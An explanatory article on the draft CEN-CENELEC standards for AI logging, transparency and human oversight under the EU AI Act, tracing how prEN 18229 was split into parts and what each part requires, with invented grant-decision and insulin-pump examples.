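# prEN 18229-1 and the draft European standards on AI logging, transparency and human oversight

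## What prEN 18229-1 is and how one draft became several

prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, meaning the automatic recording of events in an AI system. Its full title is *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put it out for comment in May 2026 to help companies meet the record-keeping rules of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Until early 2026 the same number belonged to a broader draft, which also covered transparency and human oversight. Those subjects now have drafts of their own, prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18229-3, and Part 1 covers logging only.

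The prefix prEN marks a draft European standard, FprEN a final draft and EN an adopted standard. Experts in JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI of CEN and CENELEC, write the drafts. Danish Standards runs the committee's secretariat. The committee has five working groups, and prEN 18229-1 belongs to Working Group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects". About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Organisations for consumers, trade unions and small businesses also took part.

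CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging* is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to its scope clause. The AI Act calls such an organisation a provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

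CEN and CENELEC sell their drafts, but a free sample of the logging draft runs from the beginning to clause 5.2. Public evidence on the history of the title is more limited, because JTC 21 keeps its texts confidential until it releases them for comment. That evidence consists of entries in national standards bodies' registers, experts' notices and the ETUC newsletters, whose writers caution that they do not speak officially for the committee.

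### How the AI Act uses standards

The EU regulates AI systems through product safety law, much as it regulates toys, machinery and medical devices. Under this system, called the New Legislative Framework, the law sets goals and standards offer technical ways to meet them. CEN and CENELEC place the AI Act within the framework in the introduction to *prEN 18286* (2025), a related draft on quality management. Their training slides for committee officers, *From Policy to Practice* (2026), add that legislation is mandatory and comes from public authorities, while standards are voluntary and come from private organisations.

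The relevant requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in a use or product that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 12 requires that such a system can automatically record events over its lifetime. Article 13 requires enough transparency, including instructions for use, for deployers to interpret the system's output and use it properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.

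These rules are general, so a company that wants to comply with Article 12 still has to work out which events to log, and an authority has to judge whether the company chose well. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti (2026) argued that technical standards remain essential for turning such duties into engineering practice that is consistent across many providers and that auditors can check. He has some stake in this, because StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports experts in standardisation, lists him as a chair on its page for *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Transparency*.

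A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a product that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. prEN 18229-1 does not yet have this effect. It is a draft, marked on its cover as "not a European Standard", so a provider who follows it today sees the likely requirements early but gains no legal benefit.

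Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, even after citation. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard EN AI* describes it as "one way" to prove conformity. A provider who takes another route must show with its own evidence that the system meets each requirement. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to list the harmonised standards the provider applied or, if there were none, describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body.

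The scope of the presumption depends on Annex ZA, a table at the back of a harmonised standard that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. The annex is "informative", so it adds no requirements, but the Commission will not cite a standard without one. In their slides, CEN-CENELEC instruct committees to refer to specific subclauses rather than whole sections, and to keep the table consistent with what the standard covers. The standard need not cover every relevant requirement, so a provider who followed a cited Part 1 could expect a presumption on logging but would still have to deal with transparency and human oversight separately.

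Strictly speaking, the citation creates the presumption and this mapping fixes its extent, though Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, credits the mapping with creating it. The paper is mainly about how prEN 18229-1 relates to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that was at its final-draft stage in June 2026. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice, so the international text supplies the general technical specification, and the European draft refers to it and connects it to the AI Act. For the same reason, two groups in JTC 21 have worked on logging, with Working Group 3 following the international standard and Working Group 4 the European one.

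### From request to citation

A harmonised standard on AI goes through roughly these steps:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, and CEN and CENELEC accept it. The AI request dates from May 2023, as CEN-CENELEC note, and has the number M/593 (M/613 is its amendment). Without a request there can be no citation, and once the request expires CEN and CENELEC have no legal basis for offering standards under it.
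2. Experts in a working group write a working draft and circulate it for comment.
3. The committee holds a ballot on a more mature text, the committee draft, and the working group resolves the comments.
4. The Commission assesses whether the text could qualify as a harmonised standard. At the Copenhagen meeting its representatives confirmed that they would do this before enquiry for every AI standard in the request, as ETUC reported.
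5. The draft goes to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and the public comment on it and the national bodies vote. CEN submitted prEN 18229-1 to enquiry on 28 May 2026.
6. The working group resolves the new comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final draft. In October 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip this vote when the enquiry vote is positive, according to ETUC's newsletter of November 2025.
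7. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and their members in 34 countries give it the status of a national standard without alteration.
8. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

A standard brings the presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal, which is a separate step from publication. A reader who sees that a standard has lost its "pr" therefore still needs to check the Journal. The quality management standard was published before any part of the trustworthiness framework, and Luxembourg's standards portal listed it as EN 18286:2026 in July 2026 (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

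The national stage is also why the logging draft has several names. In Germany, for example, it appears as DIN EN 18229-1. Each national body keeps its own register entry for the draft. These entries are the main record of how the document changed, but the bodies do not all update them at the same time.

### One framework, two parts, then five

The project began as a single document on trustworthiness in general, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN, the German standards body, dates the project from 20 March 2024 in an early register entry. The document had no standard number yet, only the work item number JT021008 (a work item is the committee's file for one project). It was to contain "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply across sectors, and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications.

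A task group in Working Group 4 circulated a working draft on 12 November 2024 and asked national experts for comments by 10 December. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) describes the draft as an entry point to other standards, which would hold the detail on subjects such as risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and (through ISO/IEC 24970) logging. The framework itself was still meant to answer five items in the Commission's request, which another StandICT.eu notice lists as record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

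One reason to treat these subjects together was that the framework aimed to clarify who must meet which requirement at which point in an AI system's life. For example, according to StandICT.eu, deployers can exercise human oversight only if providers have first met certain transparency requirements. But work on the subjects progressed at different speeds. In April 2025 the committee draft was still one document, and the Commission had already sent back a preliminary assessment of a provisional version, according to ETUC's newsletter that month. In June, ETUC reported that Working Group 4 would decide by the end of the month whether to split the draft.

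The group did split it, "due to different levels of progress", as ETUC's newsletter of September 2025 explained. Logging, transparency and human oversight were further along and became Part 1, which kept the original work item. Accuracy and robustness, the subjects of Article 15, became Part 2 under a new work item, JT021047. (DIN dates its entry for that item from 15 May 2025, several weeks before the deadline for the decision, so the committee had perhaps made room for a second part in advance.)

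The new scopes that ETUC published in November 2025 changed the numbering and dropped the method for adapting requirements to particular domains. Each part now offered only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on its named subjects. The role of entry point seems to have moved to another project, a technical report giving an overview of all the standards that support the AI Act.

This two-part plan was still in force in December 2025. The next public sign of a change is a register entry of 11 March 2026, in which the Serbian standards body ISS opened a project called *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 3: Transparency and human oversight*. The entry does not mention Part 1, but presumably Part 1 was to keep only logging, while accuracy and robustness stayed in Part 2. If so, the arrangement lasted less than three months. Part 1 went to enquiry in late May under the title "Logging",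 and DIN gives 29 May as the start date of its project for Part 3, which by then covered only human oversight. In July Portail Qualité listed transparency as Part 2. On 4 August DIN opened projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness.

| Part | Subject since mid-2026 | Subject in December 2025 | Work item | Item in the Commission's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Logging, transparency and human oversight | JT021008 | 3 |
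| 2 | Transparency | Accuracy and robustness | JT021047 | 4 |
| 3 | Human oversight | (no such part) | JT021056 | 5 |
| 4 | Accuracy | (no such part) | JT021058 | 6 |
| 5 | Robustness | (no such part) | JT021059 | 7 |

Neither the register entries nor the foreword of the logging draft contains a reason for the 2026 split. According to their training slides, CEN and CENELEC accept splitting a requested standard only "upon justification", so JTC 21 presumably gave the Commission a justification. The simplest guess is that the reason from 2025 still applied. Logging reached enquiry in May, DIN published the human oversight draft for comment in August, and its edition of the transparency draft is dated January 2027. Separate documents let each subject proceed when it is ready. The split also follows the Commission's request item by item, in the same order, which would explain why transparency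 replaced accuracy and robustness as number 2.

Register entries for prEN 18229-2 are still inconsistent. ISS lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", at a stage dated 6 January 2026. DIN's heading also names accuracy and robustness, but the abstract below it is about transparency. The abstract is current and the heading is most likely a leftover, since the abstract matches the lists from Luxembourg and StandICT.eu, and accuracy and robustness now have numbers of their own. In DIN's entry for Part 1, the title is the new one, "Logging", but the abstract is still that of the general framework from 2024.

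Guides written before mid-2026 need the same care. An older Portail Qualité guide gives the two-part titles, and ISS's entry for Part 1 still has "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Where a compliance checklist from that period cites prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, the material now belongs in Part 3, and material on accuracy cited as prEN 18229-2 now belongs in Part 4. The subject is therefore a more reliable way to find the right part than the number. Even the enquiry draft of Part 1 has the correct number on its cover but "prEN 18226-1" in the headers on the pages inside.

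## What the logging draft requires

The logging draft turns one short article of the AI Act into engineering requirements. Under the European Union's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* (2024), a high-risk AI system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The level of traceability has to suit the system's intended purpose, and the system must be able to record events relevant for:

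- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification" (a change outside the original conformity assessment that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose)
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects data on how the system performs after its release
- monitoring by deployers of the system in operation.

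Article 12 specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification (RBI), which identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An RBI system must log the start and end of each use, the reference database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

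Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A provider whose system runs on a customer's own servers may therefore have no logs to keep. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records they already hold under financial services law. These are the Act's rules as adopted in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, so a company setting a retention period should check them against the consolidated text.

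### Events and traceability

The free sample of the enquiry draft contains the definitions in full. It defines an event as a change of state or a change in a set of circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. A sensor's failure to send a scheduled report is therefore an event.

Clause 5.1 adds that logs record events "according to pre-defined criteria", so someone has to decide beforehand what is worth recording. Its examples are changes in:

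- inputs, such as a temperature reading, a device switching from on to off, or an alarm from a connected system
- the system's performance, the accuracy of its predictions, or its use of processing power and bandwidth
- security status
- data storage, data quality and data integrity.

These examples all concern the system and its data. An earlier version also covered changes in external factors such as users and the environment, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrotechnical association VDE. The May 2026 definition is broad enough to include these factors, but a provider who worked only from the examples could overlook events such as a clerk overruling the system.

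The period covered is also broad. According to a note to the definition, it runs from inception through field tests and conformity assessment to feedback from users. This settles a question raised in the earliest work on the subject, BSI's *AI system logging*, a proposal on the British standards body's website. The proposal used a November 2022 draft of the Act, which required logging over the system's "life cycle", and noted that this could include the results of conformity assessment or begin only afterwards. The adopted Act says "lifetime" instead, but the logging draft returns to "life cycle" and uses it in the wider sense.

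The draft defines traceability generally as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. A note specific to Article 12 adds that the logs must allow a sufficient reconstruction of how the system was functioning. The reconstruction is sufficient if a competent authority or the provider can verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and within the boundaries of its intended purpose.

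This target is fairly modest. The note does not mention deployers or the people a system affects, and a log could meet the target without showing why the system reached a particular decision. If a system wrongly refused someone a benefit, the log might prove only that the approved version was running and the authority was using it for the right task.

### The duty to log and Table 1

Under the basic duty in clause 5.2.1, the provider must design and build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life cycle, for the purposes in Article 12. The clause uses "shall", which in a standard marks a requirement rather than a recommendation ("should").

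In Clause 5.2.2, the draft goes beyond the Act. The provider must determine what level of traceability suits the intended purpose, then check the characteristics of each hazardous situation it has identified against Table 1. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a potential source of harm. The table lists characteristics and the additional requirements that follow from them.

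Under the first row, if the harm associated with any identified hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs are kept "until the harm can be identified and attributed". The sample breaks off partway through that requirement, so the other rows are not public. Although the table is titled "Traceability levels", at least this row is a yes-or-no test that triggers a specific duty, rather than a scale from low to high.

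Irreversibility triggers the duty, but how long the duty lasts depends on how soon the harm is discovered. When a robot injures a worker, the harm is obvious the same day, and the six-month legal minimum probably covers the investigation. A system that wrongly gives a patient low priority for a scan may do harm that nobody discovers for years. The row leaves the provider to estimate that delay.

### What the headings show of the later clauses

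For the rest of the draft, the public evidence is limited to headings, the short introduction and the title of a second table, "Summary of events to log", which appears in the contents list of the German edition. Clause 5.3 covers how to identify events to log and includes a subclause on "continual reassessment". Clause 5.4 covers storage and retention, followed by log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy. Clause 6 covers the contents of the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

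Clause 5.5 sorts the events into five groups, which follow the purposes in Article 12. The first two groups support the analysis of hazardous situations, and the other three cover potential substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and support for deployers. The headings of the first two overlap, so it is hard to tell from them where one group ends and the other begins. All five groups fit on about three pages, and according to the introduction the clause includes requirements for how to determine which events to log. The clause is therefore probably closer to a method for choosing events than to a list of them.

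Clause 5.6 has subclauses on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people involved in review, in the same order as the biometric minimum in Article 12. DIN's contents list for the German edition omits the heading on the reference database, presumably by mistake, since the Act requires that entry. The draft defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active and performing identification. By that definition, a station camera that compares faces with a watchlist without interruption for a month has one period of use, with one start and one end. The heading of 5.6.2 does not show whether the subclause requires more detailed records.

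### Three standards behind the draft

A provider cannot apply the logging draft without three other documents: ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, prEN 18228 on risk management and EN 18286 on quality management. These are the draft's normative references, meaning that their content forms part of its requirements.

Most of the technical detail comes from ISO/IEC 24970. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the enquiry draft of that standard, describes a log entry as typically combining metadata with content. An entry may include a timestamp, a source label, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. The logging component can sit inside or outside the AI system. The draft groups the triggers for logging into operation (software errors, outlier inputs, user requests), automated monitoring (bias, model drift, attacks) and human oversight. The system must log the inputs and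 outputs relevant to detecting events, and must do so often enough to manage the risk, for example more often during a cyberattack. According to VDE's summary of a later clause, the log also records retries, fallbacks and recovery steps for errors.

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, was not written around the AI Act. Its general requirements name only two purposes, identifying risky situations and monitoring the system. The European draft adds substantial modifications, monitoring by deployers and the biometric minimum, along with Table 1 and the table that links the clauses to the Act. Some of the international wording is also weaker. For instance, log entries "should" have a timestamp, whereas under the Act an RBI system must record when each use began and ended. A provider who followed ISO/IEC 24970 alone could therefore build a well-designed logging system that falls short of Article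 12.

prEN 18228 supplies the hazardous situations that go into Table 1. The process in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a shop page with the opening part of that draft, has the provider identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work. The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, since the draft does not specify acceptable levels.

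EN 18286 makes logging part of the provider's general compliance routine. CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, its October 2025 draft, lists record-keeping among the essential requirements for which a provider must choose and document a method of compliance. The method need not be a harmonised standard. One of the draft's examples is EN 62586-2, an existing standard that specifies to what extent to log aggregated data and raw measurements for each type of event.

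These drafts are not yet fully consistent. prEN 18228, the risk management draft, still refers to prEN 18229-1 by its old, broader title, so part of what it refers to has moved to other drafts. Their notes to the definition of "hazard" also differ. The note in prEN 18228 allows for cyber threats to be hazards. prEN 18229-1 cites that definition as its source, but its own note counts threats to the AI system only if they are themselves a source of harm. A provider could reasonably be unsure whether an attempted intrusion belongs in Table 1.

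### An illustration: deciding grant applications

The following example is invented, and its grouping of events is a guess based on the headings of clause 5.5. A city uses an AI system to decide applications for a grant that helps poor households pay for heating. The Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance. The company that developed the system is the provider, and the city is the deployer.

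The provider begins with the risk analysis. The hazard is that the system estimates yearly income from recent payslips, which will overestimate the income of seasonal workers who apply just after their busy months. The hazardous situation occurs when a seasonal worker's household applies in autumn and the system's refusal takes effect without review. The harm is a winter without adequate heating, which can damage health and may interfere with fundamental rights. These applicants may also count as a vulnerable group under prEN 18228, because a note in that draft includes people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood.

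The provider next answers yes to the first row of Table 1, because the city could pay the money later but could not undo an illness caused by a cold flat. It then has to estimate how long the harm could take to come to light. If the city audits all of a year's refusals the following January and reports at the end of March, a household refused on 2 January 2027 might not appear in any finding until the end of March 2028, almost fifteen months later. Logs deleted after six months would have been gone since July 2027. The provider might therefore set a retention period of eighteen months, which leaves time to trace each wrongful refusal to its cause. Because the city controls the logs, the provider would build in the storage and state the period in the instructions for use.

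Finally, the provider selects the events:

| Group of events in clause 5.5 | Possible log entry |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations relevant to a system presenting a risk | The system refuses an application with irregular income (with the payslips used, the income estimate and the model version) |
| Other events relevant to hazardous situations | No caseworker reviews a refusal within five days, although the procedure expects it |
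| Potential substantial modifications | A new model version or income threshold goes live |
| Post-market monitoring | The weekly refusal rate for seasonal workers rises sharply |
| Support for the deployer | A caseworker overrules the system |

An auditor could use these entries to find the affected households and see what went wrong in each case. If the provider had judged the harm reversible, the first row would have added nothing and the six-month minimum could have applied, unless another row or the system's purpose required a longer period.

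### Hazards the provider did not foresee

The log would be weakest for failures that nobody expected. The example works because the provider thought of seasonal workers. If it had not, the log might have held the decision and the model version but not the income estimate. Table 1 would not have extended the retention period, because its first row covers only *identified* hazardous situations, so there might have been no record left to examine when a welfare organisation noticed the pattern a year later.

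The risk is greater because risk analysis affects several steps. Under ISO/IEC's draft, providers must consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which detected events are relevant, and which relevant events to log. If the analysis misses a hazard, events related to it may never be detected.

The drafts partly protect against this. In the logging draft, a note to the definition of an AI system presenting a risk says that providers do not necessarily identify such risks before release. The logging capability must serve to identify situations that can lead to such a risk, so a provider can't fully defend a sparse log by pointing to a short list of hazards. The subclause on continual reassessment presumably requires the provider to revise its choice of events as it learns more, and prEN 18228 has clauses on collecting and reviewing information after release. The introduction to ISO/IEC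 24970 similarly states that nobody can fully know what is important to log until the system is running. That standard also has the provider explain and justify its criteria for relevant events in the technical documentation, so an auditor can challenge them before anything goes wrong.

But reassessment only improves future logs. It cannot recover an income estimate that the system never recorded, and a provider who relies on the logs to find new hazards will tend to rediscover the ones it already logs. Providers therefore also need complaints, audits and reports from outside. A basic record of inputs, outputs and model version for every decision would help more, because an investigator could use it to check for a hazard nobody had considered at the time. The unpublished text of clause 5.5 may require something like this, but the public part does not.

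The BSI proposal states that "logging based on the actual risks is not possible" and suggests a common format that providers could extend. It doesn't explain why, but presumably the reason is that a single standard cannot anticipate the risks of every system. The current draft leaves each provider to identify the risks of its own system. That is probably the only workable way to cover both fall detectors and grant decisions in one document, but it makes the log only as good as the provider's risk analysis and any fixed minimum requirements.

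### Full logs and data protection

Recording everything would solve the problem of missed hazards, but logging costs money and can slow a system down, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 24970. It also builds up personal data. The log in the grant example contains payslips and perhaps medical details, and under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation the city may hold only the personal data it needs, for no longer than it needs them.

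The biometric minimum in Article 12 is a compromise of this kind. It requires the system to log input data only when a search leads to a match, so the system need not store an image of everyone who passes a camera. But a missed match may leave no input to examine, which makes it harder to find out whether the system fails more often for some groups than for others.

For other systems, the drafts mostly leave the provider to balance logging against privacy. The ISO/IEC text requires the provider to identify the applicable privacy and security requirements and to explain in the documentation any limits that privacy places on logging. According to VDE's summary, third parties may see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. When Commission observers discussed the early BSI proposal, they raised a "blackbox" approach, which would also limit exposure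 by keeping the data in storage until someone needs them instead of constantly transmitting them to an authority.

The logging draft also defines de-identification as removing the link between data and the person they concern. De-identification conflicts with Table 1, because nobody can attribute a harm to a decision if the log no longer shows whose case it was. The city could keep case numbers in the log and names in a separate file with stricter access. That would reduce the damage from a leak, but the log would remain personal data, since the city could still look up each name.

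The retention period is harder to settle. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the person affected does not know about it. A household that never learns the refusal was wrong may never complain, and the public part of Table 1 gives no maximum period for such a case. The provider has to choose an end date and be ready to defend it to two authorities, one of which may find the period too short and the other too long.

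## What the drafts on transparency and human oversight require

A log is of little use to a deployer who misreads the system's output or cannot stop the system. Article 13 of the AI Act deals with the first problem and Article 14 with the second, and each article now has its own draft standard. Unlike the logging draft, neither has a free sample. The public can see only a two-sentence scope statement for the transparency draft and a detailed list of contents for the human oversight draft.

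### What providers must tell deployers

Article 13 works mainly through the instructions for use. These must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and they must suit the people who will run the system. According to VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the required content includes:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations
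- any changes to the system that the provider has determined in advance
- the human oversight measures
- the hardware and maintenance the system needs
- the logging mechanisms.

In the heating grant example, the system overestimates the income of seasonal workers. A provider who knew of this limitation would have to include it in the instructions, and a caseworker who had read them could ask seasonal workers for a full year of payslips.

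Article 50 covers a different kind of transparency. People who interact directly with an AI system must generally be told that it is an AI, unless this is obvious, whether or not the system is high-risk. A chatbot on the city's website could meet this duty with one line on the screen, which would not help anyone understand how the grant system reaches its decisions. The provider could also give the city excellent instructions for use without the applicants learning anything. Data protection law may fill part of that gap. VDE notes that people affected by certain automated decisions can be entitled to a comprehensible account of how the system used their data.

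### The transparency draft and the international taxonomy

No text of the transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, is public. Its scope statement, on StandICT.eu's page for CEN-CENELEC's draft, follows the same formula as those of the other parts, with transparency as the subject. Portail Qualité listed the draft as under development in July 2026, and VDE still described it as a draft in November. The scope statement does not specify how detailed the instructions must be. For example, a provider cannot tell whether a general warning about irregular incomes would be enough, or whether the city should receive the error rate for seasonal workers.

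The nearest public text is an international standard, ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system. One of its aims is to serve as a basis for region-specific standards, according to the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). JTC 21 also collaborated on it, so prEN 18229-2 may well borrow from it. The taxonomy has four levels:

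- The context level covers society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs.
- The system level covers matters such as intended purposes, limitations, and the uses the provider rules out.
- The model level covers technical characteristics, the data used and how correct the outputs are.
- The dataset level covers where data came from, how someone prepared them, and their biases.

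Most of what Article 13 requires falls on the system level, although the fit is uneven:

| Information required by Article 13 | Closest headings in ISO/IEC 12792 |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Basic information |
| Characteristics, capabilities and limitations | Intended purposes; capabilities; functional limitations; recommended uses; precluded uses |
| Changes determined in advance | Configuration management (a loose fit) |
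| Human oversight measures | Human factors (a loose fit) |
| Hardware and maintenance | Deployment methods (a partial fit) |
| Logging mechanisms | Logging and storing |

The taxonomy is most useful as a shared vocabulary. It defines transparency as stakeholders receiving relevant information about a system. VDE instead quotes a technical report on software testing, whose definition concerns access to the algorithm and data. The taxonomy's definition suits Article 13 better, since few caseworkers could interpret a refusal by reading source code.

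Following the taxonomy does not bring a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC adopted it "without any modification" as a European standard, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). The European pages contain only a foreword and an endorsement notice, with no Annex ZA to connect the taxonomy to the AI Act. prEN 18229-2 would make that connection. The logging and human oversight drafts also have clauses on instructions for use, so a provider will probably have to draw on three standards to write one set of instructions.

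### What Article 14 requires

The guide to human oversight from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, quotes the full text of Article 14 as adopted in 2024. Providers must design high-risk systems, including a suitable interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.

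How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
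- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

The Act's wording on automation bias is weak. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure, but the Act only requires that overseers can remain *aware* of it. A doctor who knows that people trust computers too much may still approve a wrong dose at the end of a long shift.

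Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use of the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

### How the oversight draft links measures to time

prEN 18229-3 is a short document. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British issue to 30 July, and the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft costs from €105.20. Its main clause runs for about thirteen pages, according to the contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft. In February, VDE expected the earlier combined draft to cover risk management, technical implementation, measures for deployers, biometric systems and instructions for use. All of these are still there, so the text on oversight probably changed less in the split than the numbering did.

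The clause begins with risk analysis. The first headings cover identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and selecting and documenting measures. The contents list does not define a reaction timeframe, but it is presumably the time available between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Human intervention works only if

time to detect + time to notify + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

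Suppose an insulin pump has delivered too much insulin at night, and serious harm begins after 60 minutes. The software detects the problem after 10 minutes, the patient needs 20 to wake up and read the alert, a doctor needs 10 to decide, and treatment takes another 5. The total is 45 minutes, so the oversight measure works. If the patient sleeps through the alarm for a further 30 minutes, the total rises to 75 minutes and the measure fails.

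A separate subclause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The headings do not show what the provider must do in those cases, but an automatic limit is the obvious solution. According to VDE's article on oversight, providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. A maximum dose is such a constraint, and it works even when no one is available to intervene.

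The next subclause, "Overload and conflict", addresses a problem that does not appear in an example with only one patient. A doctor who reviews four dose proposals a day for each of 300 patients has 1,200 to review, which allows 24 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift with no breaks. Reviewing only the 2% that trigger an alert would allow 20 minutes per case, but the doctor would never see errors that did not trigger an alert. It is unclear from the heading whether "conflict" means simultaneous alerts or disagreement between overseers.

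International guidance on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being developed. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a register entry for the project, dates it from August 2023. ETUC reported a ballot on it that ran until 19 February 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. Its title describes it only as guidance, whereas the scope of the European draft includes requirements.

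### Which measure fits which failure of an insulin pump

The European draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The "smart insulin pump" in AESIA's guide is a good case for testing these categories. The pump measures a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose. A doctor validates or adjusts the dose, and the patient then fills the pump with that amount and administers it. AESIA worries that a physical fault in the device could distort the blood measurement. If no doctor checks the resulting dose, the patient will inject an amount based on that distorted measurement.

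Different failures of such a pump call for different measures. The last row of this table assumes a more automated pump that delivers doses by itself, and the matching is an interpretation of the draft's headings:

| Failure | Best-fitting measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version sets doses slightly too high for patients with kidney disease | Retrospective review | No single dose looks wrong, but a monthly comparison across patients shows the pattern |
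| The sensor suddenly reports twice the previous glucose level | Alert-triggered intervention | Software can detect the jump, and the doctor can order a second blood test before the next dose |
| A hospital patient who has just started on the pump reacts unpredictably | Continuous monitoring | Nobody knows yet which readings should trigger an alert |
| A software fault orders the whole reservoir within seconds | None; a built-in dose limit | Nobody could react in time |

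None of the draft's three headings clearly covers the doctor's advance approval of every dose, though it might count as continuous monitoring. AESIA calls this arrangement human-in-the-loop and usually recommends it for high-risk systems. It is less keen on human-on-the-loop, where people review actions afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. Retrospective review takes up about two pages of the draft, and the other two headings about one each. This suggests that JTC 21 regards later review as a proper form of oversight, at least for some risks, though it doesn't show that JTC 21 prefers it.

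AESIA's guide and the draft may also differ on who decides how a system is overseen. In AESIA's guide, the deployer determines how much autonomy the system has, and the provider supplies the technical means. The draft is mainly for providers, and its headings on selecting measures come before those on what a deployer may implement. This order is closer to Article 14, under which the provider identifies the measures before the system reaches the market.

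### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

The draft has a subclause for each function that overseers need, but the headings come without definitions. The pump example shows why the functions need separate treatment. A doctor who *disregards* a proposal of eight units ignores it and works out the dose independently. To *override* it, the doctor enters five units instead, and the system has to accept the change.

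*Reversing* is more difficult. The doctor can cancel a dose that is still waiting, but once insulin is in the body, the patient can at best counteract it with sugar. A "reverse" button on such a system would be falsely reassuring unless the provider explained when a dose can no longer be reversed.

The draft calls the last function "safe state transition", and the difficulty is deciding which state is safe. Switching off an industrial robot usually makes it less dangerous, but switching off an insulin pump can endanger a patient who depends on a steady supply, so the pump's safe state might be a fixed basic dose combined with an alarm. AESIA recognises part of this problem, because it wants a way to deactivate the system immediately but also mentions a continuity plan for restoring the process the system supports.

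### What the provider can leave to the deployer

Only a deployer can carry out some measures. For example, a pump manufacturer cannot decide which doctor is on duty at a particular hospital. But if providers could pass any risk on to deployers, they could sell a dangerous system and instruct deployers to monitor it closely. The draft has subclauses on the conditions for deployer-implemented measures, on "limitations on residual risk" and on notifications that the deployer sets up.

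The limit on residual risk (the risk that remains after the other safeguards) could matter a great deal, but the heading doesn't show how strict it is. A strict limit would prevent the manufacturer from omitting the maximum dose and relying on nurses to notice excessive ones, while a loose limit might only require it to document the remaining risk.

### Two people for each biometric match

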